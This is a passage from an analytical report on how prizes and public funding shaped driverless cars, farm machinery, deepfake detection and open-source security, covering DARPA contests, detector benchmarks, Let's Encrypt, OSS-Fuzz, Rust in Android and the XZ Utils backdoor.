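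The civilian results are much easier to trace because many of the same people were involved. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited engineers from several contest teams. One was Chris Urmson, who had led Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. According to New Equipment Digest, he later ran the self-driving company Aurora. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

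Equipment followed a similar path. The 2005 contest paid only the winner, and Team DAD, a small group from California, came 12th. But the team had built one of the contest's most useful inventions, a rotating lidar that measured distances in every direction with pulses from 64 lasers. DARPA noted at the time that the team was looking for military customers. Its founder's company, Velodyne, instead sold the sensor to most of the teams that finished in 2007 and then to much of the early self-driving industry.

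Waymo now offers driverless rides to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California, it completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week, but it drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

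Driverless vehicles may greatly improve safety, since human drivers kill over a million people a year worldwide, but Congress had asked for a different benefit. The contests sped up a general capability, driving without a human, and companies that saw a large market for it were the first to get it.

Some of the technology also went towards weapons. Carnegie Mellon's team had used a gyroscope system to stabilise its lidar against vibration, and the supplier planned to sell a smaller version for satellites and weapons systems. Other teams were looking into scout vehicles and target drones. For DARPA this was a success, because its job is to serve the military in general. A funder that wanted only the protective use would have had to count it as a drawback, and the contest rules would not have prevented it.

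### Would driverless cars have come anyway?

Sensors and computers were improving quickly in the 2000s, and researchers had been working on driverless cars for decades. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. That same year a German team's Mercedes drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark and back. So an industry might have appeared without DARPA as soon as the parts became cheap enough.

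No study has estimated when that would have happened, and DARPA conceded in 2014 that the effects of its contests are not easy to quantify. There is some indirect evidence, though.

Progress between the first two races was too fast for better hardware to explain. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grew about 1.7-fold in the 19 months between them. The best distance rose nearly 18-fold, from 7.5 miles to the full 132. This comparison overstates the improvement, because a single bad turn ended the best run of 2004, but even the median vehicle in 2005 went 26 miles. DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest was largely about software. Stanley ran on six ordinary computers in the boot of a commercial car. The 2004 teams had mostly lacked time and organised effort on software, which a contest can supply.

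Europe gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the contests. Its governments and carmakers spent hundreds of millions of euros on driverless and driver-assistance research through the Prometheus programme between 1987 and 1995, and Europe had excellent engineers and sensor companies. It held no contest with comparable prizes, and its robotaxi industry is far behind America's. But Europe also had less venture capital, stricter rules and no Google, so the gap can't be due to the contests alone.

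The case that the contests sped up driverless vehicles is strongest for the start of the commercial effort. Google hired from a group of people who had spent several years building and racing complete vehicles, and without the contests that group would probably have been smaller and more scattered. Google and Waymo then took another 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, relying on a great deal of money and on advances in machine learning that came mostly from elsewhere. If DARPA had never held a race, serious commercial work might have started a few years later but with better tools, so the delay to robotaxis might have been shorter than the delay to the start of that work. A rough guess is that robotaxis would have arrived one to five years later.

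### A century of prizes for farm machinery

Single cases like this don't provide enough evidence for a firm conclusion. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers a much longer series of contests, which the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines, such as ploughs, reapers and steam engines, and the Society made 1,986 awards. It announced most of the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines under working conditions, with reapers cutting crops on a local farm.

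The study sorted machines into 12 categories and asked whether a category attracted more entries, and more British patents, in years when the Society offered more for it. The model for entries is roughly

log(expected entries) = γ₁ × log(prize money) + γ₂ × medals + controls

where the controls allow for differences between categories, differences between years, and trends within each category. Doubling the prize money multiplies expected entries by 2^γ₁. The estimate of γ₁ is about 0.105, so twice the money brought about 7% more entries. An extra medal brought 10 to 12% more. Offering more prizes also worked better than offering bigger ones. With the average value held constant, doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by about 23%.

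The results for patents are weaker, and they matter more because more entries do not necessarily mean more inventions. Over the full century, the study found no detectable effect of either money or medals on patents.

Prizes increased patenting between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated them among tillage machines, harvesting machines, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed on a fixed three-year cycle. This period gives the most credible estimates because the schedule was set in 1855, before the Society could know which fields would advance quickly. In other years it could offer prizes in fields that were already doing so, which would make prizes look more effective than they were. During the rotation, doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%, while a gold medal raised them by 12 to 16%. In harvesting machinery, which averaged 28 patents a year over the century,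 the gold medal effect would be about four extra patents.

A gold medal was associated with a 23% increase in patents whose owners paid £50 to renew them after three years, a rough sign that a patent was valuable. That estimate is not statistically significant when the model also accounts for prize money.

Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched from other categories of farm machine to follow the prizes. Inventors who never entered the shows also patented more in the categories with gold medals, perhaps because the medals showed them what farmers needed.

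A harder problem is that inventors could predict the rotation. Someone with a new reaper in 1857 might have waited for the next harvesting year to patent it, which would raise the patent count in prize years without any increase in invention. The economists acknowledge this possibility. The estimates also rest on only about ten categories and 16 gold medals over the whole century, so their precision is probably overstated. The study supports a modest effect on invention and a clear effect on participation.

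Other prizes did worse. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan matched several thousand awards made by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850 with patent records and applicants' biographies. She found that people with commercially valuable inventions typically patented them and bypassed the prizes. The Society had at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. The agricultural shows let inventors have both. This difference may explain much of the difference in results, and it suggests that prizes work better as an addition to commercial rewards than as a replacement.

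### Why prizes attract entrants but not buyers

Prize money alone rarely justifies the cost of competing. If the 195 applicants of 2005 had each had an equal chance of winning the $2 million, each one's expected winnings would have been about $10,000, which would hardly have paid for the sensors. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight together spent over $100 million. At the agricultural shows, a typical cash prize was only about a third of the sale price of one machine.

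People enter anyway because contests offer other benefits. A winning plough carried the Society's mark of approval, which was excellent advertising. Stanford's team of about 50 included students and volunteers. Its sponsors, including Volkswagen and a venture capital firm, got publicity and an early look at the technology. A contest also lets in people whom a grant committee would probably reject, and the funder doesn't have to guess which approach will work. DARPA spent $9.8 million on the 2005 contest, including the prize, and got the work of more than 1,000 people on the 43 semi-finalist teams.

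A prize funder's obligation ends when it pays the winner. After the 2005 race, someone still had to make unmanned trucks reliable, buy them in quantity, train mechanics and persuade commanders to trust them with fuel and ammunition. DARPA had set aside no money for this, and no part of the army had promised to buy anything. An advance market commitment would have paid for each truck in service, as Gavi's scheme paid for each dose. But it would have cost far more than the prize, and somebody would have had to specify a safe military truck in advance.

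Robotaxis show how expensive this later stage can be. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. That loss, which also covers the division's other businesses, was about 370 times the total prize money DARPA paid in the three contests. Investors accept such losses because they expect to own a very large taxi business.

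Nobody expected to earn that much from convoys, which are also a harder problem. A supply truck in a war has to cross bad roads while an enemy tries to stop it, whereas a robotaxi drives on mapped streets where almost everyone wants it to arrive safely. An enemy who learns that the truck brakes for any obstacle can halt it with a few crates. The driverless vehicle contests had no such opponent. DARPA's later contest for automated software defence, the Cyber Grand Challenge, did: the programs in its 2016 final had to protect their own systems while attacking others.

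The agricultural shows had less trouble with adoption because the buyers were already there. Nearly nine million people attended between 1853 and 1939, and a farmer who read that a reaper had won its trial could order one from the maker. Hospitals and town councils rarely buy security tools this way, so a funder who offers a prize for such a tool would usually also need to budget for getting it installed.

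## Public funding for deepfake detection

In 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed, DARPA began paying for software to detect faked photos and videos. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) traces the word to a Reddit user who released face-swapped videos of celebrities in late 2017. Ten years after DARPA's funding began, many published detectors do little better than guessing on clips from the newest video generators.

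### Two DARPA programmes and a contest

DARPA's Media Forensics programme, MediFor, had funding through 2020. According to FedScoop, it aimed to remove the advantage that manipulators held. Futurism put the spending at $68 million with two years of work left. MediFor's software looked for signs of manipulation, such as inconsistent lighting, and combined many such checks into one integrity score, so that an analyst with thousands of files could start with the most suspicious. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* reports that DARPA also modelled how people such as the president move their heads and faces, to compare a suspect video with the real person.

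Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, followed in 2020. It looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings. DARPA (2021) also wanted software that could identify the source of a fake and describe its purpose. The agency reasoned that a forger has to get every detail right, while a defender would need to find only one or a few mistakes. That works only while fakes contain mistakes, and companies that sell video generators have good reason to remove them because customers such as advertisers don't want them.

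DARPA made more effort to pass on these tools than it had with driverless trucks, though most of that effort came late. DARPA (2024) announced a public catalogue of SemaFor's open-source software and a new detection contest. A year later, DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) described an agreement for the Digital Safety Research Institute to continue the research, and Biometric Update reported a contract with the company Aptima to bring the tools to market.

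The best-known contest was privately funded. Facebook and its partners, including Microsoft and Amazon, offered $1 million in prizes for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said deepfakes were "currently not a big issue" for the company but he wanted tools ready, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. Fortune (2020) reported his frustration that researchers spent so much time making better fakes and almost none detecting them.

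Facebook filmed more than 3,400 paid actors and made over 100,000 fake clips for entrants in its Deepfake Detection Challenge to train on. In under four months, 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. The best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). On 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen, half of them from the internet, the winner scored 65.18%, where guessing would give 50%.

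The organisers ranked entries by log loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers "50%" every time scores −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winner scored 0.20 on unseen clips that Facebook had made, but 0.66 on clips from the internet, which is only slightly better than answering "50%" every time.

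### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar generators

To train a detector, researchers collect thousands of clips and label each one real or fake. A neural network, usually one already trained to recognise ordinary objects, gives each clip a score. After every batch, the training program adjusts the network slightly so that fakes score higher and real clips lower. Someone then picks the score above which the detector reports a fake.

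This procedure trains the network to use whatever differences separate the real clips from the fake ones, not to recognize forgery in general. Face-swapping software pastes a generated face onto a real frame, which can leave a faint border, and a detector can score very well by finding that border. A text-to-video model generates the whole scene, so its videos have no such border. The network may also learn incidental differences in how the clips were collected or processed, such as an extra round of compression applied to the fakes.

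Most tests measure AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%. One detector in the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reaches about 99% on laboratory collections but only 80 to 81% on fakes from the internet.

Old training data explains a good part of the problem, but newer data can help a lot only if it resembles the fakes a detector will later face. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made clips of people speaking in public with seven recent generators, then tested nine detectors trained on face manipulations from 2019. They retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-weight generator. Its average AUC rose from 76% to 82%, and it scored at least 93% on three commercial generators absent from its training data. But retraining on clips from a second open-weight generator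 made almost no difference, and clips from a third lowered the average to 72%.

### Tests on newer fakes

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected videos, audio and images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took single frames of real wars and disasters and used nine generators to create fake footage of what happened next. The table shows how published detectors performed, without retraining, on these two collections and on the public-speaking clips.

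| New test | AUC on older tests | AUC on new test |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious videos from 2024 | 87–96% | 50–63% |
| Suspicious audio from 2024 | 99–100% | 43–58% |
| Suspicious images from 2024 | 94–99% | 52–56% |
| Invented crisis footage, 2026 | 68–99% | 44–57% |
| Invented public speaking, 2026 | 76–94% | 44–70% |

The drop is large in every row, but these figures don't measure the share of fakes a detector would catch on a real platform. People tended to submit the 2024 material because they couldn't judge it themselves, and researchers made the 2026 fakes for testing.

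When Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of their collection, the best ones reached 82% AUC on the remaining video and 92% on the remaining audio. This was a generous test, because both parts came from the same year. The best commercial tools classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images correctly, while the team thought trained human analysts would manage at least 90%. The audio result probably overstates the tools' accuracy, since the labellers had used commercial detectors to help settle some unclear cases. The commercial advantage on images may be small, as *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better-tuned training alone brought a simple public detector to 81%.

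*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors from DARPA's SemaFor programme on images and videos from real political incidents. The detectors did poorly, scoring 30 to 57% AUC on images and 51 to 66% on video, and one classified every fake video as real. Lin and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained them on too few generators and that updates stopped when the programme ended. Unlike a repair to a software flaw, which lasts, a detector needs new training as generators change.

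In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 85% on video, against 78% for the best commercial detector. Its score may be inflated, because fact-checkers had already written about these clips and such models can search the web. Still, the spread of general AI capabilities may have done more for deepfake detection than the programmes that funded it.

Detectors do much worse when someone attacks them. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) changed the pixels of political clips by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255, which viewers can hardly see. This hid nearly every fake from detectors without special protection. It also made four of these detectors flag nearly every real clip, so a politician could use a detector to discredit genuine footage. The team's own detector, trained on attacked clips, still caught 67% of fakes after changes of two steps.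 Ordinary sharing also makes fakes harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues simulated how clips spread on social media, the share of fakes that five specially trained AI set-ups caught fell from 46% to 1.4%.

### Signed records and watermarks

The alternative is to mark media at the source, so that people can check its origin without analyzing the pixels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of origin. A camera that follows it computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture does, and stores it in a record with details such as the time and the device. The camera then signs the record with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and recompute the hash to see whether the file matches the record.

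A valid record shows which device or program signed the file, but it doesn't show that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to alter pixels slightly and another to recognise the alteration. The pattern can survive cropping and compression, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another model can destroy it.

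Adoption is uneven. Leica, Sony and Canon sell cameras that can sign photos, and Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo by default. OpenAI, Google and Adobe add signed records, watermarks or both to what their generators produce. But most older phones and cameras sign nothing, so the lack of a record proves very little. Open-weight generators often add no mark, and Cakiroglu and colleagues note that users of one such generator could remove its watermark by editing a single line of code.

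Many marks are also lost before a video or image reaches viewers. Taking a screenshot removes the signed record, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a marked video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and they had to open the description to see this. Lin and colleagues warn that when only some content is labelled, people may trust whatever has no label.

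The EU now requires generated video to carry marks that make it detectable, and China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. A California law passed in 2025 gives large platforms until January 2027 to show users the origin records that files carry, and camera makers until 2028 to offer such records. These laws may prevent much of the loss of marks and records on platforms, but criminals using open-weight models will ignore them.

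### Did the early money buy a lead?

Detection research grew quickly. Raza found roughly 30 times as many papers a year on fake videos of public figures by 2025 as in 2017 and 2018. DARPA's grants and Facebook's dataset probably contributed, but without a counterfactual we can't tell how much. Banks and other companies that check identities would have paid for some detection anyway.

Detectors had a lead over the face-swaps they were trained on, but it lasted four or five years at most. The contest winner's score on internet clips shows that the lead was already narrow in 2020, and it largely ended once generators that produce whole scenes became common, from about 2022. Platforms did little with those years. After the contest, Engadget told readers not to expect Facebook to use the models on its site anytime soon.

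Facebook had some reason to hesitate. Dolhansky and colleagues thought fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At that rate, a detector that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real videos would flag about 11,000 real videos for each fake it caught. Generated video is far more common now, but even if one upload in 100 were fake, the same detector would flag 11 real videos for every 10 fakes it caught.

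The funding probably didn't help forgers much. Meta planned to release its raw footage for work on "new generation and detection methods", and a forger can use any public detector to check whether a fake will go undetected. But the generators that overtook detection came from companies with far larger budgets that sold to film-makers, advertisers and the public.

Detection fell behind mainly because of those commercial improvements. Detectors score too low on new fakes for wider deployment alone to have prevented this. Slow deployment probably made the problem worse, though, because platforms receive new fakes early and could have used them to keep retraining the detectors. Deployment is the main problem for signed records, since the signatures mostly work but platforms discard them.

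Raza adds that researchers prepared for the wrong threat. Of 389 papers on specific kinds of fake, 71% dealt with video of public figures, only one focused on intimate images, and none focused on live fakes. There is no documented case of a fake video deciding a major election in 2024, and journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes that did appear. More of the harm came from sexual images of private people and from cloned voices. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse imagery, counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Raza sorted the papers by keyword and found few from security conferences, so the exact shares are uncertain, but counting errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

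### Where detectors still help

Matt Turek, a DARPA programme manager, compared detectors to spam filters, according to GovCIO Media. They are most useful when someone has a reason to doubt a file, because fakes are common among such files and an expert can weigh the score against other evidence. In the 2024 collection, 99% of the images that the best commercial tool flagged as fake were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. A newsroom could act on such a warning, as long as it did not treat a clean result as proof that an image was real.

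Detectors can also find traces that people can't. Volunteers in the study by Shykula and colleagues recognised only 25% of one generator's clips as fake, about as often as they mistook real clips for fakes. Three detectors reached an AUC of 80 to 84% on clips from that generator.

Fraud checks have further advantages. A bank can choose the app that records the customer, ask them to turn their head, and send doubtful cases to an employee, so a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes. But there is less direct evidence on how well these checks work. In Lin and colleagues' test, Incode, a tool for checking identities, correctly classified 91% of the political images it accepted, but most of the test images were fakes, and its AUC was only 53%. Political images are also unrepresentative of what a phone camera records when a customer faces it, so the result is weak evidence either way about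 how well Incode stops fraud.

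## Subsidies for secure open-source software

Phones, banks and hospitals all depend on large amounts of open-source software, which anyone may use, copy and change for free. It is an attractive place to spend security funding because a repair to shared software, unlike a deepfake detector, can protect its users for years.

Very few users of open-source software pay for its upkeep. Suppose 10,000 companies' products use the same free library (a ready-made software component), and its flaws cost each company $1,000 a year on average. A $1 million security review would halve those losses, saving the companies $5 million a year in total but only $500 each, so no company has a reason to pay for the review on its own.

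### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that most web servers used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send the server a short message, along with its length, and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. The flaw was two years old and put an estimated half a million websites at risk.

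OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work. Less than three weeks after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a trade body for open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, promised $3.9 million over three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and supported a few other neglected projects.

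The Linux Foundation replaced the initiative in 2020 with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), but OpenSSL kept growing. The OpenSSL Corporation had 21 staff in 2025 and earned all its revenue from support contracts. The initiative probably helped OpenSSL through the years before it had enough paying customers, though the publicity from Heartbleed might have attracted those customers anyway.

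Less famous projects stayed short of money. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw at least as serious as Heartbleed, in a library that a handful of volunteers maintained.

### Free certificates for encrypted websites

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the website encrypt what they send each other. To do this, the website needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation trusted by browsers (a certificate authority) confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but twenty years later most page loads still did not use it. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), and administrators often needed more than an hour to install one. Defenders needed to speed up the very slow deployment of HTTPS,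 since eavesdroppers already had their tools and it was too late to get ahead of them.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that engineers from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan helped to set up, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software does all the work:

1. A program on the web server asks for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a code, which the program places at an agreed address on the website.
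3. Let's Encrypt fetches the code, which shows that whoever asked controls the site, and issues the certificate.
4. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires, which has normally been after 90 days.

Automation made this very cheap. Aas and Gran (2020), in *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates*, reported that Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites in 2020 with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million. That is less than two cents per website a year.

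| Date | Page loads encrypted, worldwide | Websites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39.5% | Public launch |
| June 2017 | 58% | 46 million |
| February 2020 | 81% | 192 million |
| 2025 | About 80% | 762 million |

The first figure comes from Let's Encrypt (2016), which used Firefox browser data. The latest count of websites comes from the annual report of Let's Encrypt's parent charity, ISRG (2025). Chrome's figures, reported in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), are higher but level off at about the same time. They rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

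Encryption was already spreading before Let's Encrypt launched. In its tenth-anniversary post, ISRG gives a starting share below 30%, probably because it counts from about 2014. If so, the share grew by roughly five percentage points a year before the launch and by about 12 a year in the 18 months after it.

Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of that acceleration. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance had set off what *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) calls an "encryption rush". Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, started encrypting its free customers' sites that year. Chrome began labelling all unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025).

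The direct effect on page loads was small. Most page loads go to a few very large sites, which could afford certificates anyway. In January 2019, Let's Encrypt's certificates protected only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. If page loads followed the same pattern, those certificates directly accounted for about three of the 30 or more percentage points that encryption had gained since Let's Encrypt launched.

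The effect on small sites was much larger. After a year, 98% of the domains using Let's Encrypt were outside the million most popular, and most had not used encryption before. Free certificates probably also made the browser warnings possible, since Google would have found it hard to warn visitors away from small sites if their owners had to pay $178 a year to fix the problem. This indirect effect may well be larger than the direct one, but nobody has measured it.

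Criminals benefited too. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic, but a fraudulent site can also be encrypted. Aas and colleagues argue that certificate authorities see too little of a site's content to police it. Browser makers reduced the confusion between encrypted and trustworthy sites by warning about unencrypted sites instead of displaying a reassuring sign on encrypted ones.

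### How encryption became the default

Most website owners never had to decide to use Let's Encrypt, because their hosting companies switched on encryption for them. Aertsen and colleagues found that three of these companies, Shopify, Automattic and OVH, accounted for 47% of the domains using the service after one year. Many of their customers would never have bought a certificate. By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built in Let's Encrypt.

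Automatic renewal then kept the protection in place. Before Let's Encrypt, owners let about 20% of certificates lapse. Aas and colleagues found that 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came late. Over four renewals, about a year of 90-day certificates, 41% of sites would avoid a gap at the first rate and 89% at the second.

Once nearly all traffic was encrypted, browser makers could put more pressure on the remaining sites without annoying most people. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week. A site owner who removed encryption now would have to go to some trouble and would then lose visitors.

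Someone still has to maintain the system, even though website owners no longer need persuading. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys of one widely used type, as part of a move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Let's Encrypt also plans to cut the life of its standard certificates to 45 days by 2028. Owners whose hosting company handles certificates will probably notice neither change. Organisations such as ISRG bear the cost, and ISRG titled an appeal for funds *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a "one-and-done" project*.

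### Automated testing with OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, with support from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to find flaws in open-source software before attackers do. It uses fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. The fuzzer starts with a few ordinary files or messages and changes them at random. When a changed input makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it further. Over millions of attempts, it reaches code deep in the program. Additional checks stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, which exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

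Fuzzing is well suited to finding flaws like Heartbleed. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck ran a free fuzzer on an old version of OpenSSL and found Heartbleed in about six hours.

Google provides the computers for OSS-Fuzz and has offered outside programmers up to $30,000 to connect a project to the service and improve its tests. By May 2025 the service covered about 1,000 projects and had helped their developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in total.

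It is hard to say how much safer this made anyone. Attackers would never have found or used many of those flaws. Google uses many of the same libraries in its own products, so it would probably have tested some of them without a public programme. But most small projects had neither the computers nor the time to run fuzzers continuously, so a large share of the 13,000 repairs probably came earlier because of the programme.

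OSS-Fuzz also gives defenders a short lead on each flaw it finds. It reports the flaw privately to the developers and publishes the details after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if that is sooner. The deadline pressures developers to act, but if they miss it, attackers can read the report too. Attackers can also run the same free fuzzers, and a fix protects only the users who install it.

A fuzzer examines only the parts of a program that someone has written a test for. In 2024, tests written by an AI model found a flaw in OpenSSL that was probably two decades old, even though OpenSSL had been in OSS-Fuzz for years. Google reported 26 new vulnerabilities from such tests, so general progress in AI made an existing subsidy more productive.

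### Removing a class of flaws with Rust

Fuzzing finds existing flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. In the earlier example, where defenders fix 10% of known flaws each month, cutting new flaws from 50 a month to five would let the number of open flaws fall toward 50 instead of 500.

Memory-safe programming languages reduce the number of new flaws. In C and C++, the languages of most older system software, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't, as Heartbleed did. Rust, a memory-safe language, is about as fast, but its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could contain this mistake. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system.

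Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, paid for much of the early development of the programming language Rust from 2009. Google later used Rust in Android, mainly for new code, and left most of the old code as it was. The number of memory-safety flaws in Android then fell quickly.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
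| 2024 | Under 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The Hacker News (2025) reported the fall in memory flaws from 223 to under 50, and *Rust in Android*, by Google's Vander Stoep (2025), gives their share of Android's flaws for 2025. The shares somewhat overstate the improvement. The figures imply that Android's other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 160 in 2022, perhaps because researchers looked harder for them, and such a rise lowers the share of memory flaws even if their number stays the same. But the number of memory flaws also fell, by more than three quarters in five years.

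The fall was this fast, even though most of the old code stayed in place, because flaws are concentrated in new code. Older code has fewer, as developers gradually find and fix them. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has between a third and a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. If new code adds very few memory flaws, the total therefore falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

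Rust was one of several causes. Google also wrote more of Android in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too, ran fuzzers, and changed how Android allocates memory so that many remaining errors cause a harmless crash. But the difference between Rust and C or C++ is too large for these measures to explain. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to search it. But even if they have found only 1% of its flaws, it would still have about one-fiftieth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

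Google also has a commercial reason to keep using Rust. Its developers undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and Rust code spends about 25% less time in review. Some of the difference may reflect which teams and tasks use Rust. Still, a company that saves time with a safer language doesn't need a grant to keep using it.

This commercial demand helped Rust survive layoffs at its first sponsor, Mozilla, which cut about 250 jobs in 2020, including those of many people who worked on Rust or related projects. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Huawei had come to depend on the language, and in 2021 they joined Mozilla in setting up a foundation to support it.

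### TRACTOR and the old C code

Android's developers could wait for its old code to improve, but hardly anyone is improving the C code in many other systems. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate such code into Rust automatically, using large language models and program-analysis tools. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of producing the code a skilled Rust developer would write. This is difficult because Rust code must specify which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, information that C code does not include. A mechanical line-by-line translation avoids the problem by marking almost everything "unsafe", which leaves the flaws in place.

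TRACTOR is still a research programme. A team from four universities received $5 million from it in 2025 (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*), and MIT Lincoln Laboratory is evaluating the work. In August 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) described Intel's work on producing translations and testing at scale whether they behave like the original program. General-purpose AI models have become so good at programming that they may soon do much of the translation with or without DARPA. The programme's most useful contribution may then be its methods for checking translations, because few operators would replace a working aircraft control system with a translation they could not verify.

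ISRG has instead rewritten individual programs. It supported a Rust version of sudo, the tool that lets Linux users act as administrators, and the Ubuntu operating system included that version in October 2025.

### The XZ Utils backdoor and exhausted maintainers

Fuzzing and memory-safe languages deal with accidental mistakes, but an attack discovered in 2024 exploited a tired volunteer, Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that he was too slow. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan control over releases.

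In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a few weeks later because logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. If he had found it a few months later, it could have been on a large share of the world's servers.

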